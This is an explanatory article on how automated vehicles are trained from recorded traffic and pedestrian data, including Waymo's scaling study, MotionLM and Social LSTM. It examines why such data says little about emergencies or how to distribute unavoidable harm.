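# Learning to drive from recorded traffic and crowds: what the data can and cannot teach a vehicle about emergencies

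## How a vehicle learns from recorded traffic, and what counts as an emergency

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers once wrote most of that software by hand, as rules. Many developers now train a large part of it on recordings of how people drove, walked and cycled. These recordings, called logged data, contain the positions and speeds of road users over time, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. Training on them produces a driving policy, the function that turns what the vehicle senses into its next movement. This function is usually a neural network, which is a long formula with many numbers that are set during training.

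The recordings contain a lot of ordinary traffic and very few emergencies. In the worst emergencies, somebody gets hurt whatever the vehicle does. A society, a regulator or a manufacturer may have an ethical principle, meaning a stated rule, for how to distribute that risk, such as keeping total injury as low as possible or protecting whoever stands to suffer most. Training a policy to drive as people drove does not guarantee that it will follow such a principle.

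### One second of driving

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, or about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars 18 metres ahead.

The traditional design handles this with a chain of separate programs, or modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, explains what each sensor adds in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras pick up street signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Perception turns these measurements into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at a certain position moving at a certain speed. Prediction forecasts each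 object's path over the next few seconds (trajectory prediction), for example whether the pedestrian will walk on or jump back. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking.

Then the cycle starts again. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small system, built for the CARLA driving simulator, that makes 20 decisions a second. At that rate, the car in the example moves 70 centimetres between decisions.

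In a modular system, the perception module is typically a trained network, while engineers write the connections between modules and many of the rules by hand. If the car fails to brake, they can look for the module that went wrong. But, as Kapse explains, an early mistake carries through the whole chain, and each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not include the direction the person is looking.

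An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one trained system, in the purest case a single network that turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. Tesla moved towards this in January 2024 with version 12 of its FSD driving software. According to 42how's *End-to-End*, a network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. OODA Loop's *An End-to-End Neural Network Is in Full Control of My Car* gives the stop sign as an example. Hand-written code might make a car stop at a fixed distance from the sign, look around and apply rules about the other cars, whereas the new network learned what to do from clips of good drivers at stop signs.

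The term "end-to-end" is now used more loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent systems, most of which still contain maps, lists of objects or predicted paths. They count as end-to-end because their developers train these parts together to improve the final plan. Waymo rejects the pure pixels-to-steering version, arguing that its decisions are hard to trace. In Waymo's own system, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one trained component fuses the sensor data, another predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposal. That layer enforces limits from physics and traffic law, but Waymo calls it AI-based too, so it is not purely a set of hand-written rules.

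The design of a vehicle's driving system determines how engineers can build in an ethical principle. If a planner compares several candidate paths, engineers can add a written rule to that comparison. A network that maps pixels directly to steering has no such step, so they can introduce the principle only through training.

### Copying a driver

Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce what people did in the logged data. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, predicts the recorded action from the recorded situation. Kieto writes out the procedure in full. Each moment in the data pairs an observation (camera images, lidar, the car's own motion, the lane ahead) with three numbers: throttle and brake, each from 0 to 1, and steering, from −1 to 1. The network outputs its own three numbers, and a formula scores the gap. For gaps of up to 1 it reads:

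error = ½ (throttle gap)² + ½ (brake gap)² + (steering gap)²

Suppose the driver in the recording saw the pedestrian and braked at 0.9, with no throttle and the wheel straight. A half-trained network outputs throttle 0.2, brake 0.1 and steering 0.1. The error is 0.02 + 0.32 + 0.01, or 0.35. Training shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the recorded moments. Once the network outputs brake 0.7 and zero for the rest, the error on this moment falls to 0.02.

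The formula does not include the pedestrian, so if the driver had swerved into the next lane or failed to react at all, the same procedure would have moved the network towards doing that. Guan and colleagues describe a logged path as what one driver did under one history of interactions, not a universal optimum. Differences between drivers cause another problem. If half of them swerve left at −0.5 and half swerve right at 0.5 in situations the network cannot distinguish, steering straight ahead at 0 gives the lowest average error, although none of them chose it. Newer planners reduce this averaging by producing several candidate paths, often with a probability for each.

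Rarity makes things worse, because training minimises the average error over all moments. The final data set in Kieto's experiment held 236,882 short windows, about 3.3 hours of driving. The car was going straight in 89% of them and braking in 2%. Left turns made up about 6%, and by the end of training the error on left turns was still some 2.6 times the error on straight driving. A two-second emergency would fill about 40 windows, under 0.02% of the set. (There were none. The demonstrations came from the simulator's autopilot on roads without traffic or pedestrians, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic of rare events and says nothing about human drivers.)

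### Trial and error, and two ways of testing

Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of demonstrations by human drivers. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and the training procedure uses a reward, a number that rates the outcome, to determine which actions to make more likely. According to Kapse, rewards commonly include points for progress towards the destination and penalties for collisions. If each metre of progress adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 100, braking for the pedestrian delays the car and loses a few points, but hitting her loses 100. After enough simulated attempts, the policy learns to brake.

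When developers set the penalties used in training, they choose how much each outcome matters, whether or not they think of this as an ethical choice. If every collision carries a flat penalty of 100, hitting a pedestrian is penalised the same as hitting a parked car, and nothing in the training steers the vehicle towards the parked car instead. The developers would have to set different penalties for the two collisions to change that.

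Reinforcement learning also uses recordings. Guan and colleagues describe Urban Driver, a system whose simulator was built from real-world demonstrations and maps, and they find that imitation is still the main source of training signals in the field. A common compromise is to start with imitation and refine the result by trial and error. Waymo reports that it once relied heavily on manual driving data but now has far more driverless mileage. The company flags poor driving in those logs, generates better alternatives to train on, and also uses rewards and penalties in simulation, so the resulting policy does not simply copy human drivers.

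Open-loop testing compares a policy's output with a recording. Closed-loop testing lets the policy drive, in simulation or on a road, so that its actions affect what happens next. If the policy brakes half a second late for the pedestrian, an open-loop test adds a little error, but the next frame still comes from the recording, in which the human driver braked on time and the car has already slowed. In a closed-loop test, the car is now seven metres closer to her, and the next decision starts from there. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car.

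A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence about emergencies. The steering error of Kieto's released policy averaged about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto notes that this does not show that the policy can drive. The policy then drove for hours in the simulator without a collision, but it was alone on the road, and the result rests on the author's observation, with no logged count of failures. The reason for caution is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. It can be caused by a new city, a rare event, or the policy's own small errors as they add up.

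### Emergencies and near misses

An emergency is a situation where a collision follows within seconds unless the vehicle brakes or steers hard, or where some harm can no longer be avoided. Regulators have set the threshold for hard braking at 5 metres per second squared. Under the United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping, quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, a collision risk is imminent when braking below that rate cannot prevent the crash. A proposed amendment to the rules on automatic emergency braking, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), uses the same threshold.

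The car in the example needs to brake at about 5.4 metres per second squared to stop within 18 metres, even if it starts at once. This is an emergency, but good brakes can resolve it. If the pedestrian were only 8 metres ahead, stopping in time would take 12 metres per second squared, more than the tyres of an ordinary car can deliver. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would still hit her at about 29 km/h. It could then only reduce the speed of the impact or swerve, perhaps towards something or someone else.

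A near miss, which researchers often call a near-crash, is an emergency that ended without a collision. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, count an event as a near-crash if no contact took place, nobody planned the manoeuvre that caused the conflict, and at least one party had to evade rapidly, often with two seconds or less to respond. A safety-critical event is a crash or a near miss. Some researchers use the term more broadly; McClafferty and Walker, for example, also include less urgent conflicts.

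Such events are rare. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports on a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of some 3,400 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. Algorithms searched about 5.5 million trip files for signs such as sudden braking, and staff checked the flagged files and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near misses, about one event for every 1,300 files. Even that figure overstates how many emergencies the data contains, because a tyre touching the kerb counts as a crash.

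Near misses are the more plentiful of the two, which makes them attractive as training material. But drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to, as McClafferty and Walker observe, and a policy that copies them will do the same. More importantly, a near miss is by definition a collision that everyone escaped, so a policy can learn from it how to avoid a collision but not whom to put at risk when one is unavoidable.

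### Two kinds of crowd data

People use "crowd data" to mean two different things. The first is recordings of how large numbers of people move, such as pedestrians crossing a square, cyclists at a junction or cars merging. A single example may contain a few seconds of positions, speeds and signals, followed by what everyone did next. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses five seconds of history and the eleven seconds that follow. The second is survey data, in which large numbers of people say what a car ought to do, usually in a dilemma where it must hit one person or another.

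Recordings show what drivers did but not why. A driver who swerved towards the pavement may have judged it empty, or may not have looked. Surveys capture opinions about outcomes, but respondents don't have to react within a second and a half or guess whether the pedestrian will jump back. Deriving a principle for emergencies from either kind of data requires an argument, and the argument differs for each.

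Some developers think the recordings are enough. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises the argument of Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy that cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time and that training on human data gives them human values. (In the original trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one.) Elluswamy's examples are whether to drive around a puddle and whether to enter an empty oncoming lane briefly. The claim is plausible for choices like these, because drivers make them every day and the logs contain many examples. It does not extend to the pedestrian 8 metres ahead, because the logs contain hardly any such cases.

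### What to ask of each case

The same three questions apply to every trained model, experiment, road incident and proposal.

A description of the recordings covers who drove, where and for how long, and what the developers filtered out. A policy trained only on careful professional drivers has learned from different examples than one trained on the general public.

Imitation learning trains a vehicle to match the recorded action, while reinforcement learning trains it to maximize a reward that the developers define. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that moral scrutiny should fall on the engineers who chose the car's objectives, since it makes little sense to hold a car to a duty not to kill.

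When harm is unavoidable, a vehicle's options can be compared by expected harm, which for each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury it would cause. Suppose braking straight ahead gives the pedestrian and the passenger an expected harm of 0.2 each, while swerving gives the pedestrian 0.3 and the passenger none. Swerving has the lower total, 0.3 against 0.4, but braking is better for the person harmed most, 0.2 against 0.3. A recording of what some driver did cannot settle whether the car should minimize total harm or harm to the person harmed most. The textbook section *Social Impact* on artint.info points out that where every option is bad, a designer has to decide, explicitly or implicitly, what the system does.

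## A Waymo model trained on 447,000 hours of driving

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, improve along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers give them more text and computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues looked for a scaling law in driving by training a series of models to copy recorded behaviour, with no reward for good outcomes. According to Waymo's blog post about the work, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), no earlier scaling study in the field had used nearly as much data.

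### The recordings

The data came from nearly 6 million trips. The researchers took 59.8 million segments of up to 30 seconds from them, totaling 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. That is 51 years of non-stop driving at an average of about 20 km/h, a city pace.

Safety drivers, the people Waymo puts behind the wheel of its test cars, drove all of those miles by hand. Baniodeh and colleagues left out any miles that software had driven, fully or partly, to keep the quality high. They also removed duplicates and filtered the segments to keep the data valid, "interesting and diverse". The remaining data includes busy junctions in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, roadworks, freeways, emergency vehicles, and pedestrians and drivers working out who goes first. The researchers do not define "interesting" or give a count of near misses.

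Each training example covers 16 seconds. The model receives the first five and has to predict the other eleven. Within a segment, each example starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so a segment yields about nine examples and the whole set yields 541 million. Neighbouring examples share most of their content, so several of them can contain the same driver braking hard for the same cyclist.

### Movement as a string of tokens

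The model takes a simplified scene as input instead of camera images. The scene consists of line segments for the road, the recent states of the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of each road user. It leaves out gestures, such as a driver's wave.

The model produces its output one token at a time, as language models do with text, where a token is a word or part of a word. An earlier Waymo paper, *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), applied this idea to traffic. It divides the future into half-second steps and records how far each road user moves forwards and sideways in each step. It then expresses that movement as a change from the previous step and rounds it to one of 13 values in each direction, which gives 13 × 13, or 169, possible tokens.

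A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in each half-second. As long as it keeps its speed and direction, its token is "no change". Once it is braking at 8 metres per second squared, each step is 2 metres shorter than the one before, so its token is the one nearest to "2 metres less forwards, no change sideways". Eleven seconds of driving takes 22 tokens for each road user. The later study models eight road users at once, so each example has 176 tokens to predict.

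The model assigns a probability to every possible token at every step. With S for the scene, Aₜ for everybody's tokens at step t, and aₜᵐ for the token of road user m, the probability of a whole future is a product:

p(A₁, …, A₂₂ | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

The model predicts each road user's next move from the scene and what everyone has done so far. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 that a car brakes in the first half-second and 0.8 that a pedestrian keeps walking. If both happen, it gives 0.9 that the car keeps braking in the second half-second and 0.5 that the pedestrian stops. This two-step future has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.11.

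The model does not let two road users react to each other within the same half-second step. Seff and colleagues defend this by noting that an unimpaired driver needs at least half a second to lift a foot from the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. When the researchers also removed reactions between steps, so that the model predicted each road user separately, the predicted paths collided 38% more often. In one scene, the model considers a pedestrian alone and predicts that she will cross. When the researchers fix the path of a turning car, it predicts that she will give way. This is a reasonable forecast of what pedestrians usually do, but a planner that relied on it would be counting on her to get out of the way.

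### What the training score rewards

During training, the model receives the recorded moves up to each step and predicts the next one. The training loss is cross-entropy, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the road user actually made. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

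In ten hypothetical recorded scenes that look the same to the model, a pedestrian steps out close in front of the car. Nine drivers brake and one swerves. If the model gives braking a probability of q and swerving 1 − q, its average loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

| Probability of braking | Probability of swerving | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
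| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.9, the frequency in the recordings. This is the stated aim of Seff and colleagues, whose model is "trained to match the joint distribution of observed agent behavior". Matching the distribution avoids the averaging problem of behaviour cloning, because each action keeps its own probability.

Suppose the nine cars that braked all hit the pedestrian at 29 km/h, while the tenth swerved into an empty lane and nobody was hurt. The best-scoring model still gives braking 0.9. If instead the nine stopped in time and the tenth hit a cyclist, the best-scoring model is the same one, with the same loss. The formula has no term for injury, so the outcome makes no difference to what the model learns about the choice. (It could make a difference to the later tokens, because a car that has hit something moves differently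 afterwards.)

This holds only for scenes that the model cannot tell apart. If the input shows that the next lane was empty in the tenth scene and full in the other nine, a large enough model can learn to swerve only when the lane is empty, a much better habit. But it would learn this by copying drivers, so where they had reasons that the recording does not show, it can pick up the wrong pattern. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like imitation learning in general, has this theoretical weakness and a tendency for small errors to build up, though they report that neither prevented strong forecasts in practice.

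### What happened as the models grew

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They used seven fixed budgets of computation, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. Within each budget, a larger model trained on fewer examples because it used more computation on each one. For each budget, the researchers plotted the loss against model size, fitted a U-shaped curve and took its lowest point as the best balance between model size and number of examples.

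The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 (give or take 0.08), where C is the amount of computation, and the best number of training examples grew in proportion to C^0.44 (give or take 0.06). So with ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

With the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The researchers suspect this is partly because most of the recordings show unremarkable behaviour such as driving straight on, so a model needs a lot of data to learn less common manoeuvres. They also suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language. The small size is useful because the model can run quickly on a car's own computer.

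The loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation cut it by a similar percentage. But the curve flattened towards the end, and a formula with a floor fitted the points much better:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows and the loss approaches L∞. Some floor is unavoidable if people behave differently in scenes that look the same. In the braking example the floor is 0.33, and more data would not lower it. The floor in Waymo's results may have other causes, and the researchers mainly suspect the limited size of the data set, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of the scene. If the simplified description is responsible, richer input would help, but more hours of the same input would not.

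A smaller study by another group found a similar pattern, but the gains stopped sooner. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.8 to 11.6 million parameters on public Waymo data. Larger models did better when there was enough data. But on the largest training set, going from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters lowered the loss on training examples from 1.43 to 1.37 while the loss on new examples went from 1.48 to 1.49, so the larger model was only better at fitting examples it had already seen.

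### From prediction to driving

To test driving as well as prediction, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each model to produce a path for the automated vehicle alone, along a given route. Each model then drove in closed-loop simulation for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others were controlled by models trained by imitation, which could react to the car.

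Ten times a second, the policy generated 128 possible paths, selected one and drove the first tenth of a second of it. It selected the path with the lowest score:

score = average distance to all 128 paths − α × (progress beyond the average path)

The first part favours whatever most of the paths have in common. In the pedestrian example, a model that had learned the recorded frequencies would generate about 115 braking paths and 13 swerving ones. If paths of the same kind are identical, and a braking path and a swerving path lie 10 metres apart on average, a braking path scores about 1 and a swerving path about 9, so the car brakes. It would brake nearly every time, although the recorded drivers did so only about nine times in ten.

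The second part can overturn that result. A car that swerves keeps moving, and if it gets 20 metres further than a car that brakes, any α above about 0.4 makes swerving the winner. The researchers tuned α to make all their models about equally assertive compared with human drivers. That is a sensible way to compare models in ordinary traffic, but in an emergency the same setting could decide who is put at risk, although nobody chose it for that purpose. (The distances here are invented, and this selection rule belongs to the experiment. Waymo's cars on the road have a separate layer that checks each path.)

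Larger models failed in fewer scenes, though the improvement again levelled off. But several earlier studies had found that better predictions do not reliably produce better driving, a warning that Wang and colleagues repeat. Baniodeh and colleagues reply that the earlier work compared models of different designs, whereas they changed little except the scale. They also say that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo goes further in its blog post, saying that the result "suggests, for the first time" that scaling up can improve real-world performance, although the test took place in a simulator.

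The result's relevance to safety depends on the definition of failure. A scene counts as failed if the policy causes a collision or makes significantly more or less progress than the human driver did. The researchers describe all three outcomes as failures to imitate manual driving well.

The published curve shows only total failures, so it doesn't show whether collisions fell as fast as the other two kinds. A policy that is too slow in 90 scenes and has 10 collisions would have the same total as one that is too slow in 50 and has 50 collisions. The curve also doesn't measure severity, so a scraped bumper counts the same as a dead pedestrian. The comparison with the human driver can penalise caution. If the recorded driver passed a child at the kerb without slowing, a policy that stops and waits may fail for lack of progress.

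These choices are reasonable in a study of imitation at scale. A car that stops for everything would score well on a collision count alone, even though it is useless and can be dangerous. But the definition makes human driving the standard of success, so the test cannot identify a policy that handles an emergency better than people do.

### Learning from everyone else on the road

The test cars' sensors also recorded other road users. To test how much a model could learn from them alone, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the paths of eight of them per scene, leaving out Waymo's own car, and then measured how well the models predicted that car's path.

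The predictions were reasonably good, and they improved with computation at a similar rate. The researchers estimated that ten miles of watching other road users are as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers, based on how many miles of each the model needed to reach the same loss. They caution that all the data came from Waymo's cars, so the people in it were driving near a Waymo car and often doing much the same thing. Recordings from a roadside camera might be less useful.

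Observed miles are easy to collect, because one test car records many road users at once. Training on them means the model copies members of the public, such as the van driver who ran the red light, as well as the safety drivers Waymo selected. This could be useful for emergencies, since the public gets into situations that a careful test driver avoids. But the loss rewards accurate predictions of reckless drivers as much as those of careful ones. That is right for forecasting, where the car needs to predict what the van will do, but it becomes a problem if the same habits carry over into the car's own plan. The exchange rate of ten miles to two or three does not show whether they do, because it measures only the average loss.

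### The case for more data, and what an average hides

The argument for scale is strongest for rare situations. Baniodeh and colleagues say that more training data is needed to improve performance in the long tail, the many kinds of scene that each occur very rarely. A model may have to see a manoeuvre many times to learn it. If the manoeuvre appears once in 10,000 hours of driving, 447,000 hours will contain about 45 examples. Larger models also predicted a more varied and more accurate set of possible futures, so they were less likely to miss what happened next.

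Other groups have found the same general trend. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) lists several, including Naumann and colleagues, who found that end-to-end driving improved by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by a given factor, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The choice of data also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenes helped more than adding scenes at random. Baniodeh and colleagues leave for future work whether a model could learn more from less data if it saw more of the difficult scenes.

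The measurements support using more data, but nearly all of them are averages over mostly ordinary driving. Suppose 5,000 of the 541 million examples contained an emergency, and a new model was much worse on those, assigning the recorded reactions about one-seventh of the probability the old model did. Its loss on each would be higher by about 2, but its average loss over the whole set would be higher by only about 0.00002, too little to notice on a graph.

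One of the study's measures corrects for rarity. It sorts the recorded paths into groups such as straight, left turn, U-turn and stationary, scores each group separately and averages the scores, so U-turns count as much as driving straight. But the groups are based on the shape of a path, not its urgency. A car that brakes hard in its lane for a child has still driven straight, so its path is likely to be in the same group as thousands of uneventful ones.

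A separate score for emergencies would be a clear improvement, although test drivers have few serious crashes, even over 5.6 million miles. If the score measured how closely the model matched the recording, it would still leave the ethical question open. Given 45 examples of a driver choosing between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a wall, the model could estimate how often drivers choose the wall. Having 45,000 examples would make that estimate very precise, but would not help determine whether the car should choose the wall.

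### What the companies say about fleet data

Waymo itself does not claim that recordings of human drivers are enough. In a 2025 talk, Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, presented the scaling results for Waymo and then moved on to post-training, a further stage of training after the imitation stage. (Two other Waymo experiments, which added a reward, show what such a stage can change.)

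In an August 2026 post, Waymo again credited scaling laws for its move to fewer and larger models, which let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. That is a good argument for letting a network learn which features of a junction matter, but a rule about whom to protect in a crash is also a human prior, and a developer who wants one has to add it deliberately. Waymo also says in the post that it is impossible to find every unusual case on the road, and that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that human drivers "might unconsciously smooth over". When a driver prevents an emergency by easing off the accelerator because something feels wrong, the log shows only a car slowing slightly.

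Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, puts more weight on variety. Wayve (2025) describes a single model that learns from data gathered around the world and applies what it learns anywhere. According to an announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the data covers more than 70 countries. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports from the company's own figures that after 500 hours of additional American data, the model approached the performance it had reached in Britain. If that is right, a modest amount of data is enough to learn another country's everyday driving. But 500 hours will contain very few emergencies, so the model's response to an American emergency will depend mostly on what it learned from other data.

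Tesla's *The Future of Transport* says, under the heading "Trained on Once-In-A-Lifetime Scenarios", that the company's supervised driving system has trained on the equivalent of more than 100 years of driving scenarios from a fleet of over six million vehicles. If that means continuous driving, it is about twice the 51 years in Waymo's study. But Tesla has much more driving to choose from. According to the news site Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla says the fleet produces 500 years of driving every day, from which software selects the most valuable samples.

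With that much to choose from, Tesla could plausibly collect many more real emergencies than Waymo's test drivers encountered, which is the best reason to think fleet data might fill the gap. But the clips show ordinary drivers, many of whom react late or badly, so someone has to decide which reactions the system should copy. Tesla does not say on its page how many of the scenarios are crashes or near misses, or how it distinguishes good reactions from lucky ones.

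## Predicting pedestrians from recordings of crowds

A car choosing between braking and swerving has to estimate where the pedestrian will be a second or two later. Years before Waymo's large joint models, researchers were training models to predict this, mostly on short videos of people walking across campuses and along shopping streets.

### Less than an hour of film

Much of this research relies on two collections, ETH and UCY, named after the universities in Zurich and Cyprus whose researchers made them. Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues (2009), in *You'll never walk alone*, trained an early model of walking behaviour on the ETH videos, filmed from above at busy locations. The UCY videos were originally material for simulating crowds. Amirian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *OpenTraj*, give these figures for the main scenes:

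| Scene | Place | People | Minutes of film |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Univ | University entrance | 360 | 13 |
| ETH Hotel | Urban street | 390 | 12 |
| UCY Zara | Urban street | 489 | 18 |
| UCY Students | University campus | 967 | 11.5 |

The recordings show about 2,200 people in 55 minutes. They walk, stand around, stroll in couples, and form groups that cross each other or break up. The data contain only the positions of pedestrians, so a model trained on them can learn how people make room for each other, but not how they react to a car.

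### Social LSTM, step by step

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) replaced hand-written rules of crowd movement with a trained network. The network takes eight positions for each person, recorded every 0.4 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, so it uses 3.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 4.8.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, in this case a list of 128 numbers. Every person in the scene gets a separate LSTM, but all of them use the same trained weights. On its own, such a network knows nothing about anyone else, so the researchers added a step called social pooling. They lay a grid over the ground, centred on the person, and add up the memories of all the neighbours in each cell:

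H(cell) = sum of hⱼ over every neighbour j in that cell

Here hⱼ is neighbour j's memory from the previous step. If two people are in the cell ahead and to the left, that cell contains h₁ + h₂. An empty cell contains zero. The network combines this grid with the person's own position to update that person's memory. A memory can reflect how someone has been moving, so the network could learn to treat an approaching neighbour differently from one walking away.

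The network then uses the updated memory to compute five numbers that describe a cloud of likely next positions: two for its centre, two for its spread and one for its tilt. Training raises the probability that this cloud assigns to the recorded position. In use, the network takes its own predicted position as the next input, so an early error carries over into later steps.

Researchers score such forecasts by displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the recorded position. If the error grows by 10 centimetres at each of 12 steps, the final displacement error is 1.2 metres and the average displacement error is 0.65 metres.

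Alahi and colleagues split the recordings into five sets, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each set. Their trained network had an average error of 0.27, against 0.39 for a model with hand-written forces of attraction and repulsion and 0.53 for a simple extrapolation. They define this average as a mean square error, so it can't be compared with the errors in metres in later papers. The hand-written model predicted the final position slightly better, with an error of 0.60 against 0.61. The trained network also predicted some plausible courteous behaviour, such as a person stopping to let another pass.

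### A forecast that needs no training

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tried something much simpler on the same recordings. They assumed that everybody keeps walking exactly as they did in the last 0.4 seconds:

position after k steps = current position + k × (current position − previous position)

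This forecast was off by 0.39 metres on average and 0.83 metres at the end. The two best neural models that also made a single forecast were off by 0.44 and 0.45 metres on average, and a basic LSTM by 0.99. Extrapolating acceleration instead of speed gave an average error of 0.84 metres. The simple extrapolation that Social LSTM outperformed also assumed a form of acceleration, so it may have been a weak baseline.

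Some newer models are scored only on the best of 20 predictions. Schöller and colleagues scored their method the same way, adding random changes of direction to produce the 20 predictions. It had the lowest error averaged over the five scenes, though one neural model, Social GAN, had a lower error in three of them.

They then looked for the reason. Giving the networks one of a person's past movements instead of seven made no noticeable difference. Adding the past movements of the twelve nearest neighbours made the forecasts slightly worse. Even giving the networks the true future positions of those neighbours didn't help, and in one scene a network predicted a path straight through a group of people standing still. The networks did poorly partly because they had learned the layout of their training scenes. In the Hotel scene most people walk up and down the picture, while in the others most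 walk across it. Giving a basic network each person's movements instead of their positions in the scene cut its average error from 0.74 to 0.44 metres, and rotating the training paths at random as well cut it to 0.42.

Schöller and colleagues suggest that the neighbour data did not help either because interactions between pedestrians are too complex to predict or because they have little effect on most paths. Measurements by Amirian and colleagues support the second explanation. They divided the straight-line distance between the ends of each path by the distance the person walked. Nearly all values were above 90%, and ETH and UCY were among the datasets with straighter paths. The researchers' measure of collision risk was low for most samples, though it was sometimes higher on the Zara street.

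Pellegrini and colleagues point out, however, that people anticipate collisions and adjust their paths early. Someone who shifts 20 centimetres to the side while the other person is still five metres away has avoided a collision, but the shift is smaller than the forecast's average error. The recordings probably contain a lot of this early avoidance and very little at the last moment.

Last-moment changes in movement would hardly affect an average error. If a person walking at 1.4 metres per second stops dead, the constant-velocity forecast is wrong by 3.6 metres on average and by 6.7 metres at the end of the forecast. With one such person in every thousand, the average error for the whole set rises by less than half a centimetre.

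The result is from 2019, concerns one small set of recordings, and does not show that neighbours never matter. When Waymo's MotionLM predicted each road user separately, the predicted paths collided more often, and Schöller and colleagues themselves suggest that interactions between pedestrians and vehicles may be easier to predict. But constant-velocity prediction is still used, for example by the robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which forecasts people on straight paths.

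### Recordings made from vehicles

Recordings made from cars include the encounters that ETH and UCY lack. JAAD and PIE, two collections of dashcam video from York University in Toronto, have labels for pedestrians' actions, such as looking towards the car or starting to cross. A model can use a glance as a sign that a person has noticed the vehicle.

Waymo's Open Motion set and Argoverse 2 are much larger but record less about each person. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety data, notes that both mainly provide road users' tracked movements and a map, instead of raw camera or lidar data. A pedestrian who has seen the car and one who is looking at her phone can therefore have identical records until one of them stops.

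Larger data sets have not solved the problem of rare events either. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios, yet *A Trajectory-free Crash Detection Framework with Generative Approach and Segment Map Diffusion* (2025) uses it as its example of a data set without crashes. The researchers had to collect their own crash data to test their detector.

Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, looked for crashes in surveillance video because Waymo's motion data come from non-critical driving. From about 1,000 videos they kept 144 scenarios, extracted the paths of 385 road users involved in accidents, and labelled what each one did. The most common label was braking that made the situation safer, with 142 cases, but 83 cases were an unsafe failure to react. It is impossible to tell from the video whether those people froze or never noticed the danger. The researchers also left out videos in which the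 collision was unavoidable, because they wanted to study reactions that could still make a difference. This removes the cases in which a vehicle would need a principle for distributing harm.

### Scoring dangerous scenes separately

Some researchers score dangerous scenes separately. They often identify these scenes by time-to-collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. A car travelling at 14 metres per second towards a person standing 28 metres ahead has a time-to-collision of two seconds. The measure is good for ranking scenes, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Simulating the Unseen* that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely and that researchers don't agree on a threshold for danger.

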